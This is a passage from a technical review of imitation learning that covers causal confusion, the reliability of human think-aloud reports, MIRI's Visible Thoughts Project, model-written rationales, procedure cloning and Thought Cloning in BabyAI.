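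The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that a prize always follows. Now let it choose. It picks a box at random, and then predicts a prize with certainty, because in its training data an opened box always held one. It treats its own guess as the choice of someone who knew. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. If θ is the box with the prize and a is the box opened, the two situations call for different calculations:

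P(θ = a | a) = 1, when the expert chose

P(θ = a | do(a)) = 1/2, when the imitator chose

The notation do(a) marks an action set from outside the recorded process, which therefore carries no information about what came before it.

The error can outweigh real evidence. In a second example, four of five slot machines pay out 25% of the time, and the best one pays out 75%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator tries a machine at random and loses. The loss makes this machine three times less likely to be the best, relative to each alternative. But if the imitator treats its own random choice as the expert's, the choice makes the machine six times more likely to be the best. The imitator's estimate of the chance that this machine is the best therefore rises from 20% to 33%, when it should have fallen to about 8%.

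Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs for each kind of imitator. The one that treated its own actions as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two runs, while the one that did not was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three. The argument also applies to language models. If a chatbot guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, it then treats that sentence as though someone who had read the menu wrote it. A policy can make the same mistake with a thought trace it generates for itself.

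Neither more recordings nor a larger network helps, because the hidden information shaped every recording. Ortega and colleagues conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions", by which they mean a causal model that includes whatever the expert knew. This is one of the better arguments for recording thought. If the demonstrations included the prize's location, an imitator could learn what the expert does in each case. When it didn't know the location itself, it could then guess, act on the guess without mistaking it for knowledge, and revise it according to the result.

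Asking the expert to label the imitator's own runs, as in DAgger, also removes the delusion. But an expert who can see the prize never needs to look for it, so the labels never demonstrate searching. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) notes that both cloning and DAgger often give poor policies when the learner has to gather information for itself. Another approach is to hide some of the information from the expert, who then has to search for it, and a clone can copy the search. According to *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), a clone's success on unseen tasks depends on the information the expert had as well as on the number of demonstrations.

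### Choosing the inputs from a causal diagram

Researchers in causal imitation learning try to handle hidden factors without asking the expert anything. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) simulates a four-legged robot, the "ant", that has to cross a maze in wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass, whose reading also depends on the wind. The compass helps predict the expert's turns in the demonstrations, but when the wind changes, the imitator steers the robot into walls.

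Their method starts from a diagram of what influences what and uses it to work out which inputs a policy can safely rely on. Here it keeps the robot's position, joint angles and velocities and discards the compass. In a second set of mazes, where tremors disturb a humanoid robot's vibration sensor, the method discards that sensor. The table gives the percentage of successful runs after the wind or tremors changed. IQ-Learn is a method that also practises in the environment.

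| Maze | Expert | Cloning, all inputs | Cloning, safe inputs | IQ-Learn, safe inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 84.3 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 19.1 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

Removing a single misleading sensor raised cloning's success rate from 0% to 78% in the medium ant maze, without any training on reasoning. In the large ant maze, the clone with safe inputs initially followed the expert's path but then drifted off it, so choosing the right cues does not prevent compounding error. The last row is weak evidence because even the expert rarely succeeded.

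Somebody has to supply the diagram, though, which is easy for a wind that the experimenters programmed themselves but would be very hard for a city street. In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) instead search the data for an instrumental variable, which changes what the expert responds to but has no connection with the hidden factor, so any effect it has on the actions must run through the observed state. Their method tests whether a candidate variable qualifies, and it allows for the hidden factor influencing actions over several time steps.

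### What a stated reason adds

A reason can show which cue matters even when the training data can't. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) shows this most clearly. Its agents learned by reinforcement, from rewards for their own attempts rather than from demonstrations, but the ambiguity is the same as in the driving example.

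In one experiment, agents entered a room with several objects and earned a reward for picking the odd one out. During training, the right object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could use any of the three as a cue. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape, a third a unique texture, and a fourth had nothing unique. One group of agents trained on rewards alone. The other three groups also had to predict written explanations as an extra output. These mentioned only colour for one group, only shape for another and only texture for the third. The agents received no explanations during the test.

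Without explanations, the agents mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature to learn. Agents given explanations chose by the explained feature more than 85% of the time. The rewards were identical in all four groups, so the explanations determined how the agents generalised.

Shape and texture were equally good answers in this task. The agents followed whichever feature the explanations named, and presumably would have done the same if the explanations had named the wrong one. If the driver said she was slowing for the children when she was really avoiding a fine, a policy trained this way would learn to slow for children, which might be preferable but would not copy what she was doing.

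In further experiments on related tasks, agents benefited from having to predict the explanations, but not from receiving them as input. Explanations drawn at random from other rooms did not help, and ones that fitted the room but ignored the agent's behaviour helped much less than ones that responded to it. A program wrote all the explanations, so, unlike human commentary, they were always true and relevant. Lampinen and colleagues also say that explanations are not necessary for learning, and that enough data might work instead.

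Two years later, a partly overlapping team showed how far imitation alone can go. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues trained an agent only on the actions of an expert that runs experiments. Each episode has five variables that influence one another in a new, unknown pattern. The expert first changes each variable in turn to see what happens, then uses what it found to push a chosen variable as high as possible.

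Variable D never influenced variable E in training, directly or indirectly, but in the test it was the strongest influence on E. The clone had to discover and use this. It earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had given the highest value so far. In a version with ten variables, it also experimented correctly on combinations it had never seen.

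This success is consistent with the prize-and-frog argument, because the expert here starts out as ignorant as the clone and has to find things out in full view, so no hidden knowledge shapes its actions. The other conditions are demanding, since the clone must be able to experiment at test time, have a memory long enough to hold the results, and have trained on an effectively unlimited supply of varied examples. The 2023 paper used explanations again in a more complex version of the odd-one-out task, with images as input. Explanations also allowed clones to generalise from training data in which the possible cues always coincided. Reasons therefore seem most useful where the demonstrations never separate the cues and the policy has no chance to separate them itself.

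### Finding the fault in a trained policy

The usual warning sign is a policy that predicts held-out demonstrations well but performs badly when it acts. Compounding error produces the same pattern, so the next step is to remove a suspect input, such as the speed or the earlier frames, and retrain. If prediction gets worse and performance gets better, the policy was probably relying on that input in the wrong way. This isn't conclusive, because removing an input also reduces the number of ways an observation can be unfamiliar.

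Good performance in familiar conditions doesn't show that a policy relies on the right cues. While the wind blew as it had in the demonstrations, the methods that used the compass did about as well as those that ignored it, and sometimes better. Tagor and colleagues saw the weakness of using the compass only after the wind changed. A useful test therefore has to break the correlation between the cue and the expert's action. For example, an engineer can switch the brake light on by hand on an empty road, or put children on a street with a limit of 50, and compare the policy's action with what the expert would do.

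Training several copies is also worthwhile, because testing only one can give a misleading picture of what a policy learns from the recordings. Codevilla and colleagues trained two driving networks that differed only in their random seed. One ran into other vehicles much more often, and the other tended to stop when nothing was in the way.

Wen and colleagues' test for whether a policy is copying its last action is easy to run because it needs only logs of the expert's actions and the policy's. If the policy's next action is much easier to predict from its previous actions than the expert's next action is from the expert's previous actions, the policy is probably repeating itself.

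Where an expert is available, the most informative measurement is the policy's error in the states it reaches itself. Park and Levine trained policies on the same information but scaled the inputs differently. The policies had almost the same held-out error but very different success rates, and error in the states they reached themselves tracked success better. However, this measure counts a different but equally good action as a mistake.

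Any test that breaks a correlation requires someone to suspect the right cue, and few people would think of the awning. The random masking that de Haan and colleagues use partly avoids this problem. Policies that see different subsets of the input disagree most in states where the choice of cue matters, so an engineer can ask the expert about those states first.

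## Obtaining a record of the demonstrator's thought

The explanations in Lampinen and colleagues' odd-one-out experiments were always true and relevant, because a program with access to the correct answer wrote them. Someone who trains a policy on human demonstrations rarely has such a program, so the explanations have to come from another source. Their cost and reliability depend on that source.

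The most trustworthy traces come from a solver, a program that finds its actions by planning or search. Translating its internal states into words, as Hu and Clune did, gives correct records, and their number is limited only by computing time. But solvers exist only for tasks that engineers can already specify completely, such as mazes and grid worlds, and there is less need for a clone when a program can already do the task. The traces also leave out anything the translation rules have no phrase for.

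### Whether people can report their own reasoning

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when the experimenters asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.

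Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often have no direct access to the process behind a choice and instead name a plausible cause. Outside observers who are only guessing tend to name the same cause. The person's report is right only if that cause happens to be the real one. If this applies to the driver outside the school, she will say she slowed for the children, since careful drivers do that, and a stranger in the passenger seat would have said the same.

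Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that the value of a report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. People can report what they are attending to, or were attending to a few seconds ago, because it is still in short-term memory, but they can't report what was never there. Saying thoughts aloud as they arise may slow people down, but it doesn't change the course of their thinking. Asking them for something they would not otherwise attend to, such as a reason for every move, can change it, because they have to work out an answer. The stocking shoppers had to explain an influence they had never noticed, so on this account their error is unsurprising.

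The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and what they intend. So for someone collecting traces, "there's a child by the gate" is better evidence than "I slowed down because of the child".

Tacit skill is harder to record. With practice, people stop attending to the intermediate steps of a task, so an expert's report leaves out steps that a beginner's includes. Bratko's students, for example, could balance a pole but couldn't write down how they did it.

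Less practised people say more, but they are often wrong. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) recruited 240 people online to think aloud while solving problems that needed no special knowledge. Their sessions produced 1,346 usable transcripts, with a median length of 326 words, but only 507 reached a correct answer. Anyone training a model on these transcripts would have to discard most of them or teach the model the mistakes too.

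Coding such transcripts by hand is slow, but software can now do some of it. For *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, a mathematical reasoning task. Their software transcribed each recording and turned it into a graph of the player's search. The graphs agreed moderately with the work of human coders.

### Shoppers' reasons and narrated video

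Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *OPeRA*, tried to collect people's reasons soon after they acted. They recruited 84 people to shop on Amazon as usual for four weeks, with a browser extension that logged their clicks, scrolls and searches. After certain actions, there was an 8% chance of a pop-up asking for the reason, such as why the shopper had used a filter or added a product to the cart. In the end, 51 people contributed 692 shopping sessions with 28,904 actions, but only 604 reasons, about one for every 48 actions.

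The questions are well timed by Ericsson and Simon's standard, but most are poorly worded. The shopper still remembers what she was looking at, but a question that begins with "why" invites her to give a plausible cause instead of recalling what she was thinking. The pop-up for scrolling is safer because it asks what she is looking for. Having to justify one click may also affect her next one.

To test whether the reasons were useful, Wang and colleagues gave four language models a shopper's history and had them predict the exact next action. They conclude that earlier reasons generally help, but the results are mixed. In runs without the shoppers' personal profiles, GPT-4.1 made seven more correct predictions out of 902 when the reasons were included and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made six more, but DeepSeek-R1 made two fewer and Llama 3.3 made four fewer. So few actions had a reason attached that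 a large effect was unlikely. The reasons also appeared only in the models' prompts, so the experiment doesn't show what training on them would do.

People in narrated videos are already talking, so they don't need pop-ups to prompt them. For *HowTo100M* (2019), Miech, Zhukov and colleagues gathered 136 million clips from 1.22 million instructional videos on tasks such as cooking and home repair. When they checked 400 clips by hand, the narration mentioned something visible in only about half of them. Narrators talk to an audience, often before or after the action, and they tend to explain what the viewer should do rather than what they were thinking. Video also doesn't record how hard someone grips an object or which keys they press, so someone has to infer the actions as well as the thoughts.

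### The Visible Thoughts Project

Another option is to pay people to write their thoughts down. In November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, announced a plan to do this, called the Visible Thoughts Project. MIRI hypothesized that training language models to produce visible thoughts would make them easier to understand. The training might also make them more capable, but that was not the goal.

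MIRI planned to use text adventure games, in which a player types what a character does and a "dungeon master" writes what happens next. Language models were already good at English prose, and MIRI thought an unusually introspective author could write down how they came up with the next passage.

In MIRI's example, the player is a new student at an academy of magic that is under attack by zombies. Someone out of sight shouts. Before writing the reply of the player's roommate, the author notes that the roommate recognises the voice as that of an aggressive fire mage and doesn't know about the zombie. In the passage that follows, the roommate worries that the mage will set the academy on fire. The thoughts had to help produce the text, not explain it afterwards.

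Each step would contain about 250 words of thoughts, 50 words of story and a short action by the player. The thoughts would cover events in the fictional world, how the story worked (such as where the tension lay) and facts to remember for later. Authors could also record when they got stuck and had to rethink. MIRI estimated that a run of 1,000 steps would take a skilled author two months. About 100 runs would be needed, or roughly 30 million words and 20 author-years.

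MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten complete runs, or $20 a step, and a further $1 million, or $10 a step, to anyone who could show they were able to produce 100 more. It also offered $20 a step for partial runs. The first to meet its standard, in January 2022, had 266 steps, and the team that produced it, led by LessWrong forum member Vanilla_cabs, earned $5,320.

MIRI planned to train a model on the finished dataset to predict the next thoughts from the story so far, and then the next passage from the story and the thoughts. MIRI would check whether someone reading the thoughts could predict where the story was going, and whether editing a thought changed the story in a controllable way. *CausalDriveBench* later applied much the same editing test to driving models.

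Readers of the announcement worried that authors would write the passage first and rationalise it afterwards. One reader suggested having one person write the thoughts and another write the passage from those thoughts alone. Another pointed out that human game masters plan a great deal at the start, then run many exchanges with little thought and think hard only at critical moments. Requiring similar amounts of thought at every step could therefore distort the record or lead authors to make thoughts up.

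From March 2023, MIRI paid $10 a step for all new runs, and in May 2024 it closed the project. According to its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI had hoped to get a new type of dataset and to find someone who could build an organisation to produce it, but neither happened. Meanwhile the field had changed, and a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily still useful more than two years later.

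Two months after the announcement, Wei and colleagues showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that a large model will write out intermediate steps if its prompt includes a few worked examples, with no extra training. Getting a model to produce visible thoughts no longer required 20 author-years of writing. It was still unclear whether those thoughts explained the model's output, which was what MIRI had wanted to find out.

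### Reasons that a model writes afterwards

Models can also write the reasons for people's actions, at a much lower price. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) collected recordings of people doing 22,625 tasks on their own computers, averaging 18.6 steps per task. The recordings cost about $20,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote the reasoning for about $0.60 a task, or roughly 3 cents a step.

The model does this in three roles. As a "reflector", it compares the screenshots before and after each action and judges whether the action was correct. If the action was wrong, it notes what was wrong, and training skips that step. As a "generator", it writes the thought behind each action, using the goal, the earlier steps and notes, the action, and the screenshots, where a red marker shows where the person clicked. As a "summariser", it clarifies the description of the goal and grades the recording.

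This system makes use of people's mistakes. Earlier projects required flawless demonstrations, which contain no examples of recovering from an error. Someone who opens the wrong menu and backs out provides such an example, and the reflector's note records why they backed out.

Wang and colleagues tested the resulting models on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software. Training on about 27,000 recordings with actions alone gave a success rate of 4.4%, and the full method gave 18.5%. But the full method also changed the screenshot history and the mix of training data, so the whole gain can't be credited to the reasoning. In a narrower comparison, using the same 17,000 recordings and base model, short thoughts in an earlier style gave 11.5% and longer thoughts with reflection gave 15.3%. They suspect that the longer thoughts improve self-correction. They did not try equally long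 thoughts with the wrong content, so the extra text itself could also have helped.

Much of the benefit didn't depend on writing thoughts at run time. The full model scored 16.9% when it output only its next action and 18.5% when it wrote a thought first. When it also described the screen, the score fell to 17.6%, apparently because the descriptions included irrelevant details that led to errors.

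The main weakness of reasons written afterwards is that the writer already knows the action and can nearly always find a plausible reason for it, like the observers in Nisbett and Wilson's account. In the school street example, a model would probably write about the children whether the driver had been watching them or the speed camera. It would be choosing between the two explanations based on its own idea of sensible driving, without any new evidence about the driver.

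Synthetic reasons may not need to match real thought if the aim is only to predict actions better. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a reason for each of 230,965 recorded shopping actions, with real customers' think-aloud sessions as examples. They state that these reasons are not meant to replicate real thought. Training on the reasons as well as the actions raised the share of next actions predicted exactly from 16.7% to 17.3% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 9.3% to 15.8% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

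Model-written thoughts also differ in style from what people say. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compares remarks by students using tutoring software with a model's attempts to continue them. The model's versions were too coherent, wordy and confident. Training on such text would give a policy few examples of the hesitations that show where a person was unsure.

### Inferring the thoughts behind existing text

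Published text also records behaviour without most of the thought behind it. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, tried to add the missing thought to mathematical web pages. They gave GPT-4o-mini a passage and the text before it, and had it write the background knowledge and reasoning that would lead from the earlier text to the passage. They then trained TinyLlama, a small language model, on 480 million tokens (word fragments) of web pages with these thoughts inserted. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

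| Training data | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| About 17 times as much original text, without repetition | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Pages rewritten to include reasoning | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated passages | 22.4 | 20.2 |
| Thoughts paired with their own passages | 25.4 | 33.6 |

The most informative comparison mixes the thoughts with unrelated passages. On MATH, this mixture produced most of the improvement, so much of the benefit there probably came from explanations by a stronger model. On GSM8K, however, pairing each thought with the right passage made a large difference.

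Ruan and colleagues also tested whether a model could improve using thoughts it wrote itself. They first trained TinyLlama on a smaller set of GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, then had it write four candidate thoughts Z for each new passage X. Each candidate received a weight:

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X)

Here p(Z, X) is the probability that the model would produce the thought and then the passage, and q(Z | X) is the probability that it would write the thought after seeing the passage. A thought that is easy to write only in hindsight has a high q and a low p, so its weight is low. The method picks one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and trains the next model on the result. Scores on MATH improved for at least three rounds.

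### Keeping the reasoning that helps predict the action

Ganai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, use the same weight to decide which reasoning is worth including in robot training data. Reasoning traces for robots usually follow a fixed template. In their experiments with robot arms, the template has seven kinds of reasoning: a plan, a list of visible objects, the current subtask, an explanation of the subtask, the next movement, an explanation of the movement, and the position of the gripper. Their method, R&B-EnCoRe, has four steps:

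1. A pretrained model writes all seven kinds of reasoning for each recorded action.
2. The method leaves out each kind at random, with a probability of 20%, and trains a policy on what remains. In about half the examples the reasoning comes before the action, as it would in use. In the others it comes after, so that the policy also learns to explain actions in hindsight.
3. The policy writes several explanations of each recorded action. The method weights them by the formula above, with the action in place of the passage, and keeps one.
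4. A new policy trains on the traces that were kept.

The omissions in step 2 are random and carry no information about the action, so the average weight of traces that include a given kind of reasoning equals the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action after that reasoning. If this probability is 0.6 when the trace includes the gripper's position and 0.3 when it doesn't, traces with the position will have twice the weight on average. This weighting doesn't require anyone to judge whether the reasoning is well written or true.

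On the simulated tasks of Libero-90, the policy succeeded 79.5% of the time with the selected traces, compared with 78.6% with all seven kinds and 75.9% with no reasoning. The gain over all seven kinds is small, but the policy generated only half as much text. The method mostly kept movements, subtasks and gripper positions, and kept the list of visible objects in only about a fifth of the traces.

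The differences were larger on a real robot arm. Ganai and colleagues ran 468 trials, in which four policies each attempted nine tasks 13 times. The policies generated no reasoning during these trials, so any benefit from reasoning came from training on it. The table shows the number of successes out of 39.

| Reasoning in the training data | Familiar tasks | New target objects | New or distracting scenes |
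|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 17 | 21 |
| All seven kinds | 35 | 14 | 25 |
| Random kinds | 29 | 21 | 22 |
| Kinds selected by R&B-EnCoRe | 35 | 29 | 30 |

On familiar tasks, the full template did as well as the selected traces. With new target objects, it did no better than training without reasoning, while the selected traces led to about twice as many successes. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the full-template policy needed extra training to act without first writing out its reasoning. In separate trials where the policies did write out their reasoning, the selected traces cut the time per step from more than five seconds to about three. Slow steps often caused the arm to drop what it was holding.

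As a further check, Ganai and colleagues added subjective descriptions of the weather to the training data for legged and wheeled robots that had to find a path. The filter kept these descriptions in about 37% of traces, less often than any other kind of reasoning. Random selection would have kept them in half, so the filter reduces irrelevant reasoning but leaves much of it in.

R&B-EnCoRe also scores reasoning only by how well it predicts actions in the recorded situations. If a candidate trace for the school street mentioned the bakery awning, the method could well keep that trace, because the driver brakes there in every recording.

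## Training on thoughts and actions together

The agents in Lampinen and colleagues' odd-one-out experiments predicted explanations as an extra output, so they could choose an action without using the explanation. In procedure cloning and Thought Cloning, by contrast, the policy first produces a thought and then bases its action on it.

### Copying a search through a maze

Many of the "experts" in imitation learning are programs that plan or search before they act. Behaviour cloning keeps the action that such a program chose and discards the computation behind it. Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, keep both. Let s be the situation, a the action, and x = (x₀, x₁, …, x_L) a series of snapshots of the program's memory as it works. The policy learns the probability of the snapshots and the action together:

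p(a, x | s) = p(x₀ | s) · Π p(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁, s) · p(a | x, s)

The product runs over snapshots 1 to L. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the whole expression, which is a sum with one term for each snapshot and one for the action. Without the snapshot terms, this is the ordinary behaviour cloning loss. When the policy runs, it has no access to the program, so it generates the snapshots one after another, and then the action.

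The simplest test is a maze on a grid, where the agent moves up, down, left or right towards a goal. The expert finds its way by breadth-first search:

1. From the agent's square, the search spreads to every open neighbouring square and records the move that led there.
2. It spreads from those squares in the same way, and continues until it reaches the goal.
3. It then works back from the goal to the start, marking the squares along the route.
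4. When it marks the agent's own square, the mark gives the move to make.

Each snapshot is a copy of the grid that shows which squares the search has visited, the move used to reach each one, and which squares it has marked on the way back. A snapshot depends only on the one before, so Yang and colleagues simplify the formula and train a single network to turn each snapshot into the next. In a new maze, the policy applies this network repeatedly until the agent's square is marked. If that takes too long, the agent moves at random.

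Yang and colleagues trained policies on 5 to 40 mazes and tested them on 10 new ones. Procedure cloning reached 100% success on new mazes, while behaviour cloning scored 0% on the larger, 32-by-32 mazes. The behaviour-cloned policy solved nearly all its training mazes, so its network was big enough for the task, but it had learned nothing that helped it solve new ones.

The difference is so large partly because the task suits the method. Each step of the search follows the same local rule in every maze, which is to visit the open squares next to those already visited. A snapshot of a 32 by 32 maze contains 1,024 squares, so even a few demonstrations give the network many examples of this rule. The clone, by contrast, has to predict the right move directly from the whole layout, and it has seen at most 40 layouts.

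### Thought as a step or as a side task

Yang and colleagues also trained a policy that predicted the search record as a side task. This amounts to assuming that the action and the record are independent once the situation is known:

p(a, x | s) = π(a | s) · p(x | s)

The side task can still help, because one network learns both outputs and may pick up useful features from the record. But the policy doesn't compute its action from the record. The side task improved on plain cloning in the smaller mazes (16 by 16 squares) but did not help in the larger ones. When a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through mazes, the side-task policy did about as well as procedure cloning on the training mazes but worse on new ones.

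Both policies learned from the search, so the advantage of procedure cloning over the side task must come from how the policy used the record, not just from having it. Procedure cloning also runs its network many times for each move, which gives it more computation. Yang and colleagues have some evidence on the effect of this extra computation. They tested a value iteration network, which repeats a planning-like step up to 40 times internally but learns from actions alone, and it also failed to generalise to new mazes. They think it needed far more data, since its inventors had trained it on 5,000 mazes.

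### Other kinds of procedure

In a simulated manipulation task, two robot arms with spatulas sweep a pile of particles into two bowls. The scripted expert is given the exact positions of the objects, but the policy has only a camera image and the positions of its own arms. The "procedure" is the point the expert is currently moving towards, either the centre of the pile or the position of a bowl. With 1,000 demonstrations, policies that predicted this point before acting got 83.9% of the particles into the bowls, compared with 78.2% for the best previous method. The 83.9% is the best score at any stage of training, so it somewhat overstates performance.

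That point is the current goal, which Bratko said was missing from records of human operators. It falls far short of a chain of reasoning, and it helped much less than the search record did in the mazes.

The third kind of expert plays five miniature Atari games using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates hundreds of possible futures before each move. The full search is too unwieldy to copy, so Yang and colleagues record only the state the expert plans to reach 15 steps later and the moves that lead there. The policy first predicts an image of that future state, then predicts the moves in reverse order, ending with the one to make now.

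All the demonstrations came from versions of the games without randomness. In one test, the game had a 10% chance of repeating the previous action instead of taking the one the policy chose. In another, available for three of the games, the difficulty increased during play. Procedure cloning scored higher than behaviour cloning in every game tested under each change. The tree search performed poorly with random repeats unless it was extensively tuned, so in that test procedure cloning could outperform the search it was trained to imitate.

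The method has two drawbacks. Generating the snapshots takes time at every step, and an engineer has to decide how to write down the expert's computation, which may take some trial and error. The snapshots recorded the whole memory of a search in one of these tasks, a current target in another, and a finished plan in the third.

### How Thought Cloning works

Hu and Clune replaced snapshots with English sentences. Their experiments use BabyAI, a simulated grid world with nine rooms containing coloured doors, keys, balls and boxes. The agent sees only the 7 by 7 squares in front of it, and not through walls or closed doors. A typical mission is "put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key". This can take hundreds of steps, because the agent has to search the rooms for the objects and may need to unlock doors.

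The training data are 1 million trajectories from the hand-coded solver, with its internal states translated into English. The solver's solution to the mission above takes 213 steps. While it looks around, the thought is "explore unseen area". When it heads for a door, the thought becomes "open green door to explore", and for the last eight steps it is "pickup green key to complete pickup mission". Most thoughts include a purpose as well as a plan, because the solver may open the same door either to explore or because the mission requires it, and the actions alone would look identical.

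At each step, the policy works in two stages:

1. The thought generator receives the mission, everything observed so far and all earlier thoughts, and writes a new thought.
2. The action generator receives the mission, the observations and the new thought, and chooses an action.

If m is the mission, o the observations, z the thoughts and a the actions, the loss for one trajectory is

L = −Σ [ α · log p(zₜ | m, o₁…oₜ, z₁…zₜ₋₁) + log π(aₜ | m, o₁…oₜ, zₜ) ]

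The sum runs over the steps t. Hu and Clune set α to 2, so errors in the thought count double. For example, if the policy gives the correct thought a probability of 0.5 and the correct action a probability of 0.9, the thought adds 2 × 0.69 = 1.39 to the loss and the action adds only 0.11. (A small extra term discourages the policy from becoming too certain of its actions.)

### Success on familiar missions

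Hu and Clune compared Thought Cloning with several policies trained on actions alone. The table shows the average success rate over five training runs, on new layouts and missions of the same kind as those in training.

| Policy | Parameters (millions) | Training episodes (millions) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 20.6 | 1 | 91.2 |
| Behaviour cloning, double data | 20.6 | 2 | 91.4 |
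| Behaviour cloning, larger network | 83.9 | 1 | 91.9 |
| Behaviour cloning, larger network, double data | 83.9 | 2 | 92.7 |
| Thought Cloning architecture, no thought loss | 82.5 | 1 | 65.5 |
| Thought Cloning | 82.5 | 1, with thoughts | 96.2 |

Thought Cloning failed on 3.8% of missions, about half the failure rate of the best behavioural clone. Doubling the number of action recordings made little difference, so with this much data, adding thoughts helped more than adding recordings.

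The plain clone with the larger network is a better baseline than the control without the thought loss, which Hu and Clune present as the fairest comparison. The control has the same two-part architecture as the model trained on thoughts, but its first part passes raw numbers to the second instead of words, and both parts learn only from the actions. It did far worse than a plain clone a quarter of its size, and its results varied widely between runs. This suggests that the architecture is hard to train without thoughts, so beating the control proves little. The model trained on thoughts beat the larger plain clone by 4.3 percentage points.

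Thought Cloning also learned much faster, but this is harder to interpret because its learning rate was ten times that of the plain clone. The learning rate controls how much each update changes the network.

Adding language doesn't guarantee an improvement. Hu and Clune also quote a score of 85.2% for Think Before You Act, a contemporary system that learned from a similar number of BabyAI episodes with language. Plain cloning scored higher in Hu and Clune's own tests, but Think Before You Act also had a different design, so language may not be the reason.

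### Longer and more complex missions

Hu and Clune rated the difficulty of a mission on two scales. Behavioural difficulty is the number of steps in the solver's solution, with an average of 84 in training and a standard deviation of 69. Cognitive difficulty measures the complexity of the instructions:

complexity = (tasks to go to, pick up or open something) + 2 × (tasks to put one thing next to another) + (constraints on the order)

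Mission complexity ranges from 1 to 9, with an average of 2.7 in training and a standard deviation of 1.6. Missions counted as out of distribution if they needed more than 175 steps or had a complexity of 4 or more.

These thresholds are low. The mission with the blue ball and the green key has a complexity of 3, and changing "and" to "and then" would raise it to 4. Its recorded solution comes from the training data but is already longer than 175 steps. Even the most extreme test missions, with more than 425 steps or a complexity of 9, could occur in training, though rarely. Based on Hu and Clune's probabilities, a million training missions would include up to about 57 with more than 425 steps and 160 with a complexity of 9. The test missions also had the same rooms, objects and rules as the training missions.

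Thought Cloning beat behaviour cloning at every level of difficulty on both scales, and its lead grew as the missions became more extreme. Hu and Clune take this as support for their hypothesis that language helps agents generalise. But we would also expect the lead to grow simply because the missions are longer. Suppose one policy has a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step and another has a 0.05% chance. Over 84 steps, they succeed about 92% and 96% of the time, much like the larger clone and Thought Cloning on familiar missions. Over 425 steps, they succeed about 65% and 81% of the time. The gap grows from about 4 points to about 15, although neither policy has become worse at handling a single step.

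An experimenter could test novelty separately from length by using short missions with something new, such as an object and task never paired in training. Hu and Clune did not report such a test.

They did test adaptation by training both policies further on the harder missions. Thought Cloning again performed better at every level except complexity 4, where both were almost perfect. It presumably also learned from the solver's thoughts on the new missions, so it again had more information than the clone.

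Finally, Hu and Clune replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's. The agent's success rate was then close to perfect on nearly all missions, including the hardest. Since the agent reliably acts on correct thoughts, its weakness lies in the thoughts it writes itself. The result also shows that its actions depend on the thoughts, which the loss alone doesn't guarantee. It isn't evidence that the agent itself generalises well, because the solver was doing the planning.

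The agent also announced nearly all its actions other than movement before taking them. Hu and Clune halted it whenever its thoughts contained a plan for a kind of action they had declared unsafe, which prevented almost all such actions.

### Learning to recover from wrong thoughts

An early version of Thought Cloning did well in training but often failed in tests. Hu and Clune found out why by reading the agent's thoughts. They had used teacher forcing throughout training, so the action generator had only received the solver's correct thoughts. In tests it received the agent's own thoughts, which were sometimes wrong, and it had not been trained to recover from those errors.

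The *Supplementary Material for Thought Cloning* (2023) describes a mission in which the agent had to put a blue box and then a green box next to a purple door. At step 53, the agent wrote the wrong thought, "pickup blue box to complete putnext mission". It repeated this thought until the mission timed out at step 2,880.

A shortcut may also have contributed to this. The thought generator receives its own earlier thoughts as input, so it can repeat the last one, just as a driving policy can repeat its last action. In the 213-step example from the training data, the thought changes only 23 times, so repeating the previous thought would be right about 89% of the time.

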